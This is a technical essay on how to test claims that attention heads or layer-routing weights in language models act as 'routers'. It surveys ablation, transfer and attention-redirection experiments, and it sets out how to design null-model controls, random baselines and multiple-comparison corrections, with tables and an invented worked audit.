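Block Attention Residuals are an architecture with explicit routing weights, which route information across layers rather than between tokens. In an ordinary transformer, residual connections give each layer's output a fixed weight of 1. In this architecture, each attention layer and multilayer perceptron receives a weighted average of earlier versions of the same token's vector, with weights from a softmax. In *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?*, Javadov (2026) tested whether larger weights mean larger effects. The results aren't direct evidence about attention heads, but people also infer from attention patterns that larger weights mean larger effects.

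As a control, Javadov loaded an ordinary Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters into this architecture and used a fixed rule for the weights. If $S$ versions are available, the current one gets

$$\frac{e^3}{S-1+e^3},$$

and the others share the rest equally. The current version's weight is 0.95 when there are two versions and 0.74 when there are eight, whatever the text. The measured average was 0.840, exactly as the rule predicts.

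Removing the current version from this control model still lowered the right answer's log-probability by 8.24, so a fixed rule can produce a large ablation effect.

The table shows results for a model of the same size that learned its routing weights during training. The task was to look up the value paired with a key. "Damage" is the fall in the correct answer's log-probability after removing a source and rescaling the remaining weights.

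| Source | Weight in attention layers | Damage | Weight in perceptrons | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token embedding | 0.195 | 0.13 | 0.228 | 6.38 |
| Most recent completed block | 0.099 | 0.02 | 0.085 | 0.06 |
| Older blocks | 0.368 | 1.89 | 0.083 | −0.19 |
| Current version | 0.338 | 2.44 | 0.603 | 1.25 |

The mismatch is clearest in the perceptrons, where removing the embedding did five times as much damage as removing the current version, even though the embedding had less than half the weight. The mismatch is much less striking in the attention layers because their two largest weights are nearly equal.

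Averaging may explain part of the gap. The weights are averages over all layers at the final token, but almost all the damage from removing the embedding came from the first third of the layers, and the ablation wasn't limited to the final token. A fairer comparison would measure weights and damage at the same layers and tokens. The study also covers only one trained model, which answered 54% of four-choice questions correctly.

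### Moving a head's output into another prompt

If a head carries the instruction to add, putting its output into a subtraction prompt should make the model more likely to add. Quirke tested this in instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, and collected four kinds of evidence using questions about arithmetic, comparisons, dates, clock times and properties of digits.

1. **Ablation.** Quirke looked for heads whose removal damaged one kind of question more than the others.
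2. **Decoding.** A simple probe tried to identify the kind of question, or the operation it required, from the heads' outputs.
3. **Restoration.** After removing a head, Quirke restored its original output at either the prompt's tokens or the answer's tokens, and measured how much of the damage this repaired.
4. **Transfer.** Quirke replaced a head's output with its output on a donor prompt that required a different operation.

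The transfer test needs controls because a head's output may contain more than the operation. In the matched-context control, both prompts require the same operation but differ in other ways. If transferring the head's output between them changes the scores as much as in the original test, the head is moving general context. In the same-answer control, the prompts require different operations but have the same answer. A similar effect in this control would suggest that the head's output favours a particular answer, whatever the operation.

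Head 0.0 in Qwen passed the first three tests on clock times. Removing the group of five heads it led reduced performance by 1.88 nats on these questions and by at most 0.49 on others. The probe could decode task information from the selected heads, and restoring head 0.0 at the prompt's tokens reversed 82% of the effect of removing it. Moving its output from an addition prompt to a subtraction prompt raised the log-probability of the donor's answer by 1.21, but the increase was 1.34 in the matched-context control. Even impossible answers became more likely, so the head was not carrying addition specifically.

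Transferring the output of other heads had almost no effect. Restoring Llama's head 0.5 repaired all the damage on questions about digits, but transferring its output changed the donor answer's log-probability by only 0.001. Mistral's head 25.12 gave nearly the same result for dates. None of the heads in the transfer test carried an operation cleanly into another prompt. The full test covered about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and question type.

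The failures for heads 0.0 and 0.5 are not very surprising. Both heads are in the first layer, where each token's vector contains little beyond its own identity and position. They could carry a word such as "after", but not the result of earlier processing.

A failed transfer counts strongly against a claim only if the test could have detected a success. Quirke checked this using function vectors, which are averages of a model's internal vectors over examples of a task. Adding one while the model processes a new prompt can make it perform that task. In Qwen, adding a function vector raised success on comparison questions from 27% to 80% when the prompt didn't say which comparison to make, but success stayed at zero when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite comparison.

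The head tests resemble the second case, because the recipient prompt still specifies its own operation and other heads can still read that instruction. An experiment on a small model trained on addition and subtraction gave some evidence that an inserted vector can override an explicit instruction. Inserting the vector raised the success rate from 4% to 94%, compared with 33% for the strongest random control. But this worked in only one of three training runs, and it changed the vector that passes between layers, not a head's output. Quirke's results therefore don't support the claim that these heads carry operations, but they don't refute it either.

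### Redirecting a head's attention

Zou and colleagues had more success with heads that help a model report a position. They showed a model ten labelled words and, without changing the text, added a vector representing a concept to the model's internal state at one of them. The model had to give that word's label or answer "none".

In runs with an added vector, Zou and colleagues replaced each head's output at the last token with its output from a run without the vector. One or two heads per model had the largest effect on whether the model named the right position, and they called these "router heads". Adding the vector made these heads attend more to the token just after the altered word.

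They then added the vector at one word and forced the router heads to attend only to the token after a different word. The table shows how often the model named each position, averaged over three types of labels (digits, letters and number words).

| Model and label order | Redirected position | Altered position | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, usual order | 62.1% | 1.7% | 35.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, shuffled | 64.2% | 1.5% | 30.6% |
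| Llama-3.1-8B, usual order | 65.6% | 4.6% | 25.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, shuffled | 74.3% | 3.2% | 10.4% |
| Gemma-3-12B, usual order | 40.4% | 34.4% | 24.4% |
| Gemma-3-12B, shuffled | 31.6% | 20.9% | 37.2% |

Shuffling the labels tests whether the model relies on a fixed link between position and label, such as always calling the third word "2". The answers still followed the redirected attention, although less reliably in Gemma. Zou and colleagues selected the heads using only digits in the usual order, so the other label settings are also a fair test of whether the result generalises.

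This supports the claim that the model's behaviour depends on the router heads. The change in their attention also supports the claim that where they attend depends on the input, if the model's altered internal state counts as part of the input.

The evidence about what the head carries is more limited. Zou and colleagues had not altered the word at the redirected position, so there was no sign of alteration there for the head to copy. It probably carried the position or its label. Information about which word had changed seems to affect where the head attends, not what it copies from there.

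The redirection of the router heads lacks a matched-head control. Zou and colleagues did compare the "gate heads", which influence whether the model reports any position at all, with random heads from the same layers. A similar control for the router heads would redirect other heads in the same layer, preferably ones with similar attention and output sizes. Forcing a head to put all its attention on one token may also deliver far more of that token's value vector than the head normally would, so the experiment should include smaller changes in attention.

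Another experiment partly addresses this second problem because it used head outputs produced without forced attention. Starting from a run with no added vector, Zou and colleagues inserted the gate heads' outputs from a run with one word altered and the router heads' outputs from a run with a different word altered. The models output the position of the altered word from the router heads' run in 38% to 40% of trials, and the position from the gate heads' run in 3% to 5%. The transfer succeeded, but it was easier than the one Quirke attempted because the text was identical across runs and contained no instruction to name a different position.

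### Finding the signals that cause a head to attend

Redirecting attention shows what happens when a head reads from a different token, but not why it normally attends to the token it does. *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) looks for the causes in what earlier parts of the model write into the vectors of the attending and attended tokens.

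Their method starts by splitting a head's query-key matrix into pairs of directions $u_k$ and $v_k$ with strengths $\sigma_k$, a technique called singular value decomposition. The score for token $d$ attending to token $s$ becomes

$$x_d^\top W_Q^\top W_K\,x_s = \sum_k \sigma_k\,(x_d \cdot u_k)(v_k \cdot x_s).$$

Each term is large only if both vectors contain the matching directions. Usually a few terms account for most of the score. The vectors $x_d$ and $x_s$ are sums of the embeddings and the outputs of earlier heads and perceptrons, so the method can trace those few terms back to the components that produced them. These traces also revealed signals that cause attention sinks.

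Softmax makes this harder, because a token's attention also depends on the other tokens' scores. Franco and Crovella replaced softmax with a simpler quantity, the token's score minus the average score of the others. This difference can give credit to irrelevant components. Suppose a token and one rival both score 5, and eight other tokens score −5. The first token gets 50% of the attention. If some component lowers the eight scores to −10, the difference rises from 8.9 to 13.3, but the token still gets 50%.

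Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, corrected this by recalculating the actual attention weight. Their method removes individual combinations of component and direction, starting with the most influential, until the head's attention to the token falls below a threshold. On the indirect object task, the average number of links in a trace fell from 639 to 154 in GPT-2 small and from 7,086 to 215 in Gemma-2 2B. Most of the links in the earlier traces were therefore not needed to explain the attention.

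They also had a language model describe each signal and checked whether the description was a better fit for texts that strongly activated the signal than for random texts. By this test, 63% of signals in GPT-2 small were interpretable, compared with 31% in Gemma-2 2B. Heap and colleagues' results for sparse autoencoders suggest that a random-weight model would be a useful baseline for this test.

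Removing some of the signals changed performance on the indirect object task while barely changing the token vectors overall, so at least some of the signals affect the model's behaviour. But they explain only why a head attends to a token, not what it copies from that token.

### When probes suggest the wrong route

A probe can find information at a token even if no later token uses it. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, demonstrated this with small transformers trained to find one digit of a number $N$ written in base $B$. The digit's position, $D$, counts from zero on the right, and the answer is

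$$\left\lfloor \frac{N}{B^D} \right\rfloor \bmod B.$$

For $N = 300$, $B = 16$ and $D = 1$, the textbook method divides 300 by 16 to get 18.75, rounds down to 18, and takes the remainder when 18 is divided by 16, which is 2. Three ten-layer models averaged 99.8% accuracy on new combinations of number and base.

Probes suggested that the models followed these steps. At the token containing $D$, a linear probe recovered $B^D$ almost perfectly and explained 96% of the variation in $N/B^D$. But probes could also recover much of this information from untrained models, in some cases nearly as well, so these results are not enough to show that this token calculates the quotient and attention then carries it to the answer.

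Darade and Thorat tested the proposed route by replacing only the keys and values that the answer positions read from the $D$ token. They took the replacements from donor prompts that differed in just one of the three numbers.

| What differed in the donor prompt | Original answer | Donor's answer |
|---|---|---|
| $N$ | 100% | 0% |
| $B$ | 100% | 0% |
| $D$ | 0% | 99.8% |

If the route had carried the quotient, changing $N$ or $B$ should have changed the answer. Only changing $D$ had any effect, so the answer positions were receiving information about which digit to find, not a partly finished calculation. A search for the most important attention links showed that $N$ and $B$ mostly reached the answer positions by separate routes.

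This is better evidence about content than a successful probe or a damaging ablation, because changing one number at a time shows what the route does and doesn't carry. The intervention covered all the heads that read from the $D$ token, so it doesn't show which head carries $D$. It also doesn't show how the model combines the three numbers at the answer positions, where it may still calculate the quotient.

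## How should the controls for a routing claim be designed?

Darade and Thorat could tell what their route carried because each donor prompt differed from the original in only one number. Any control for a routing claim should likewise change only one thing, so a null model should keep everything about the real head except the claimed property. If it also changes something else, either change could explain a difference in the results.

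"This head is a router" can mean five different things, and each needs its own control.

| Claim | Control | What to hold fixed | Withdraw the claim if |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attention pattern has a certain shape | Mask-only baseline and row-permuted copies, on new and varied text | Mask and text length; for permuted copies, also sharpness | The head scores no higher than the controls, or the shape disappears on new text |
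| Training produced the shape | Untrained and shuffled-weight models | Architecture, mask, text, size of weights, sharpness and method of choosing the head | The best heads in these models often score as high |
| Where the head reads depends on the input | The best fixed pattern, on texts in which the supposed target moves | Wording and length, as far as possible | Attention stays at the same position or distance when the target moves |
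| The model's behaviour depends on the head | Ablation of matched heads | Number of heads, layer, attention or output size, prompts and replacement method | Matched heads do as much damage, even after removal of likely backups |
| The head carries the named content | Transfer of its output from a prompt that differs only in that content | Everything else in the prompt, and the size of the change | Donors with the same content have as much effect, or nothing happens in a test that can detect a real transfer |

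Passing one test does not reliably predict passing the others. Li tried to use measurements of heads' weights and attention patterns to predict which heads matter most under ablation. None of the measurements predicted this in GPT-2, Pythia-410M or Llama-3-8B, although some helped identify previous-token heads.

### What a null model should keep

Suppose a head gives 90% of each token's attention to the previous token and spreads the rest evenly over the other visible tokens. The table compares it with two nulls on a 128-token text.

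| Measurement | Head | Mask-only baseline | Row-permuted copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average entropy, in nats | 0.71 | 3.88 | 0.71 |
| Share of attention on the previous token | 0.90 | 0.035 | 0.035 on average |

If the claim is that the head reads the previous token, comparing its entropy with the mask-only baseline is misleading, because a head that attended just as sharply to arbitrary tokens would show the same gap. The baseline preserves too little of the head's attention pattern, so sharpness can be mistaken for routing. The row-permuted copies preserve too much for this measurement. Shuffling a row never changes its entropy, so the gap would be zero for any head.

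Researchers have to choose the null and the measurement together. The previous-token share works with either null, but Li's study shows two ways the Kreiss constant can mislead. This constant, which reflects how far repeated attention can amplify differences between tokens, was $\sqrt{128} = 11.314$ for every real and null pattern because the causal mask fixes it, so it could not distinguish real patterns from null ones. Some matrices without a causal mask score 1, so every head would look remarkable compared with them. After Li subtracted the part that the mask forces, head 4.11 still scored about the same as its equally sharp row-permuted copy.

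A shuffle can also accidentally break the causal mask. *Pattern-Based Matrix Analysis Under Permutations* notes that applying the same reordering to queries and keys does not preserve the causal triangle. A random reordering moves, on average, half of the off-diagonal weight above the diagonal. Any difference between the original and reordered patterns could then come entirely from the broken mask.

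Ablation controls need the same care. *Spatial Induction Heads* (2026) studies transformers that predict cellular automata, grids of cells that change according to a rule. The experimenters zeroed the attention weights on the cells that their proposed mechanism should read. As a control, they zeroed the same number of weights at random positions in the same time step. This control matches the number and timing of the weights but, like Manvi and Tajreen's random edges, not the amount of attention removed.

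### Testing the measurement first

Before running a real model, researchers should check that their measurement can distinguish a router from the mask-only baseline. The simplest way is to construct a router of adjustable strength:

$$A = (1-s)\,U + s\,R,$$

where $U$ is the mask-only pattern, $R$ is a perfect previous-token pattern and $s$ is the strength. Over 128 tokens, the previous-token share is 0.035 at $s = 0$, 0.13 at 0.1, 0.52 at 0.5 and 0.90 at 0.9. The measurement therefore responds to routing, and adding realistic noise would show how weak a router it can detect. The Fiedler value after complete Sinkhorn normalisation is 0 at all four strengths, so this check would have exposed the problem in *Part 1* before any run on GPT-2.

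*Part 1* tested its entropy code, which returned $\ln n$ for uniform attention and 0 when each token attended only to itself. These tests can catch coding errors, but they can't show how the mask affects entropy because the uniform pattern had no mask.

*Pattern-Based Matrix Analysis Under Permutations* ran a more demanding check on 20 synthetic heads of each known type. It scrambled the order of the tokens, then recorded how often its method identified the right type and by what margin. Li tested the code on textbook matrices with known answers. A measurement isn't worth running if it can't detect a constructed router, but one that passes may still fail on real heads, which are messier.

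Interventions need positive controls too, especially when the result is negative. Quirke tried to make Qwen switch between addition and subtraction inside problems such as $(a+b)\times c$ by adding a vector between layers. The model gave the other operation's answer in 0 of 32 trials in each direction. If the true success rate were $p$, the chance of seeing no successes would be $(1-p)^{32}$, which falls to 2.5% at $p = 0.109$. The 95% confidence interval therefore extends to 10.9%, well below the 30% reference effect Quirke had chosen in advance.

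This rules out a large effect for that vector in that layer, if the intervention worked. Quirke required evidence that the vector changed the model's output without disrupting answers when the operation stayed the same. A similar test in Llama failed before any vector was added, so Quirke counted it as no evidence either way. Even in Qwen, one direction of the multiplication test barely changed the output, which weakens that null result. Quirke also had no example of a successful switch at the same layer.

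### Choosing heads and reporting effects

Suppose none of a model's 144 heads has any effect, and the measurement errors are independent and normally distributed. The highest-scoring head will still score about 2.6 standard errors above zero on average, but its expected score on new data is zero. Researchers should therefore choose heads on one set of prompts and measure their effects on another.

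Randomly splitting the prompts may not be enough if both halves use the same names and sentence templates. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) screened heads, ranked them on a separate set of prompts and fixed the list before measuring any effects. It then replaced each head's output with its average over control prompts that shared no names or templates with the test prompts. Averaging over many prompts also kept the replacement from introducing one particular wrong name.

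Statistical significance alone is weak evidence that a head is special. Li scored how strongly each head's attention pattern can amplify differences between tokens, and tested whether that score differed from the scores of the head's row-permuted copies, correcting for the number of heads.

| Model | Heads significantly different from their copies | Higher | Lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 137 of 144 | 12 | 125 |
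| Pythia-410M | 368 of 384 | 38 | 330 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1,023 of 1,024 | 2 | 1,021 |

Nearly every head differed from this null, usually in the opposite direction from the few that Li considered routers. A useful report therefore gives the direction and size of an effect, with an interval. Huang, for example, gives a 95% interval of 0.353 to 0.474 nats for the average damage from removing a selected head. This interval comes from resampling the test prompts, so it doesn't include the uncertainty from choosing the heads on a single split of the data. Researchers should also check that heads keep roughly the same ranking in two halves of the data, because an unreliable measurement can hide a real difference.

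Preregistration means writing down the prediction and the criterion for success before seeing the results. Li's hypothesis was that attention sinks make a head amplify differences between tokens less. Li therefore predicted that in at least 90% of certain heads, the sink would form no later than the drop in amplification. This held for 202 of 213 heads in Pythia-410M (94.8%) but only 15 of 19 in Pythia-160M (79%), which Li reported as a miss.

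A criterion is useful only if the result could go either way, which was not true of the masked-BERT test in *Part 1*.

### How many random draws does a test need?

Suppose a researcher compares a head's score with the scores of $B$ random controls. If the head is no different from the controls, all $B+1$ scores are equally likely to be the highest, so the head comes first with probability $1/(B+1)$. More generally, if $k$ controls score at least as high as the head,

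$$p = \frac{k+1}{B+1}.$$

The smallest possible p-value is therefore $1/(B+1)$. Ten controls can't give a value below 0.09, however large the effect.

Testing many heads requires a stricter threshold, because about 7 of 144 ordinary heads would fall below 0.05 by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 144 heads,

$$\frac{1}{B+1} \le \frac{0.05}{144} = \frac{1}{2880}, \qquad \text{so } B \ge 2879.$$

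| Heads tested | Corrected threshold | Minimum number of draws |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/20 | 19 |
| 5 | 1/100 | 99 |
| 144 (GPT-2 small) | 1/2,880 | 2,879 |
| 1,024 (Llama-3-8B) | 1/20,480 | 20,479 |

With 2,879 draws, a head fails if one control matches it, but with 10,000 it still passes if two do. Choosing five heads on separate data first reduces the minimum to 99 draws per head.

The Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which Li used, is less strict. It limits the expected share of false positives among the heads that pass, rather than the chance of any false positive. It sorts the p-values and finds the largest $r$ for which the $r$-th smallest is at most $0.05\,r/144$. If 12 heads all beat every control, their threshold is 1/240, so 239 draws are enough.

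Drawing more controls doesn't help if there are too few distinct ones. A head in GPT-2 small has 11 other heads in its layer, so a layer-matched test of that head can't give a p-value below 1/12, or 0.083. Groups of heads have many more possible controls. Huang's five heads, three of which were in the same layer, have 10,164 layer-matched control sets.

Researchers can avoid a separate correction for searching many heads by repeating the whole search in each random model. Each model then has the same number of chances to produce a high-scoring head. For example, they can use the same procedure to choose the best head in the trained model and in each of 19 random models, then compare the chosen heads on new text. If the trained model's head scores highest, $p = 1/20$.

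### The dead salmon argument

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found apparent brain activity related to the task because it didn't correct for making many comparisons. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability research has a similar problem. It proposes running the same interpretability method on randomised networks and calculating a p-value with the formula above.

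In one paper, probes on every layer of trained BERT predicted whether film reviews were positive much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only probes on the middle layers beat those on the random copies. With guessing as the only baseline, the trained layers would have appeared to add information that was already available from the words themselves.

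A third test predicted the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160M's vectors. The token embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation, and still explained about 38% after passing through random layers. The trained layers did only slightly better, although the difference was statistically clear by the end.

The same procedure works for any score that a researcher can calculate in a random model, although none of these experiments tested attention heads. It protects against mistaking the effects of architecture and chance for learning, but doesn't show that an explanation is the only one that fits.

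*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example in which two components, $A$ and $B$, both copy an input of 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either component is 1. Keeping only $A$ or only $B$ reproduces the output perfectly, so a researcher could report either as the whole mechanism. Setting $A$ to 1 when the input is 0 changes the output to 1, which refutes the explanation that uses only $B$, and the same test on $B$ refutes the explanation that uses only $A$.

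### Auditing an invented head

In this invented example, a researcher studies a model with 12 layers and 12 heads per layer. Each 40-token prompt is a letter that begins "Dear Priya" and ends "Yours, Tom", followed by a question asking who the letter is addressed to. Across 20 prompts, head 7.4 puts an average of 62% of the last token's attention on "Priya". The researcher's first description is "head 7.4 routes the addressee's name to the end of a letter".

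The researcher checks the measurement with a constructed router, then uses 200 letters to confirm that head 7.4 is the best candidate. The researcher reserves another 200 letters, with different names and templates, for testing. The plan includes three p-values, so the corrected threshold is 0.05/3, or 1/60. The head's own layer has too few control heads for a p-value to reach that threshold, so the researcher uses the 59 other heads in layers 5 to 9.

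| Test | Head 7.4 | Control | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention to the addressee | 0.58 | 0.025 with equal attention | The pattern is real |
| Same search in 99 shuffled-weight models | 0.58 | 0.19 at most | Training produced it ($p = 0.01$) |
| Greeting moved ten tokens later | 0.54 on the name | 0.03 on its old position | Attention depends on the text |
| Sender's name placed first | 0.07 on the addressee | 0.52 on the sender | The head doesn't select the addressee |
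| Damage from mean ablation, in nats | 0.30 | 0.04 on average, 0.12 at most | The model depends on the head ($p = 0.017$) |
| Damage to letters minus damage to stories | 0.03 | 20 of 59 heads at least as high | The head isn't specific to letters ($p = 0.35$) |
| Rise in donor's name after transfer, in nats | 0.22 | 0.02 for an unrelated name | The head carries the name |

The original letters always mentioned the addressee first, so they couldn't show whether the head reads the addressee's name or whichever name comes first. Changing the order showed that it reads the name that comes first, whoever it belongs to. Zou and colleagues shuffled their labels for a similar reason.

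Removing the head did almost as much damage when the model had to recall the first person mentioned in a story, so the head's role is not specific to letters. In the transfer test, the researcher inserted the head's output from a letter to Maya into a letter to Priya. This made "Maya" more likely but changed the model's answer to "Maya" in only 3% of letters, so the head contributes to the answer but does not determine it.

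The researcher thought of the first-name explanation after seeing the test results, so it has to be tested on new data. It predicts that when the sender's name comes first, removing the head should help the model name the addressee. In 200 new letters of this kind, removing the head raises the right answer's log-probability by 0.11 nats, with a 95% interval of 0.06 to 0.16.

The researcher's final description is: "In short letters and stories, head 7.4 reads mainly from the first personal name and makes the model more likely to answer with that name. Training produced this attention pattern, and the model depends modestly on the head." The researcher withdraws the claims that the head identifies the addressee and that its function is specific to letters.

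### Objections to the controls

A head can be useful even if its attention pattern comes from the architecture, so training and usefulness need separate controls. In *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, models with 36 fixed attention patterns recalled far more values than models without those heads. Letting the fixed patterns continue to train improved perplexity by only 0.01%.

Many of the controls take little compute. Huang's main experiment, including 1,000 draws for each control, took 199 seconds on a laptop without a graphics processor. The draws reused the measured effects of single heads, so they needed no further runs of the model. Ablating every head takes much more compute in a large model. Researchers can start with a constructed router and the mask-only baseline, which take almost no compute, and then ablate only the heads that pass.

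Researchers who have tested only a head's attention pattern can report the pattern without calling the head a router. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work from its proposals because exploration is meant to find hypotheses, not test them.

The hardest objection to answer is that every choice of null influences the result. In *Borrowed Geometry*, head 26.28 looked much more important when compared with heads that had similar activations than with heads that had similarly large output matrices. Closer matching may not settle which comparison to use, because four properties, including these two, together explained only 15% of the variation in damage across the 32 heads in that layer.

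Both comparisons are valid, but they test different explanations. A researcher should therefore choose the comparison before seeing the results, by asking what else could plausibly have produced the effect, and name it in the claim. Otherwise the researcher can easily try several comparisons and report the one that makes the head look most important.
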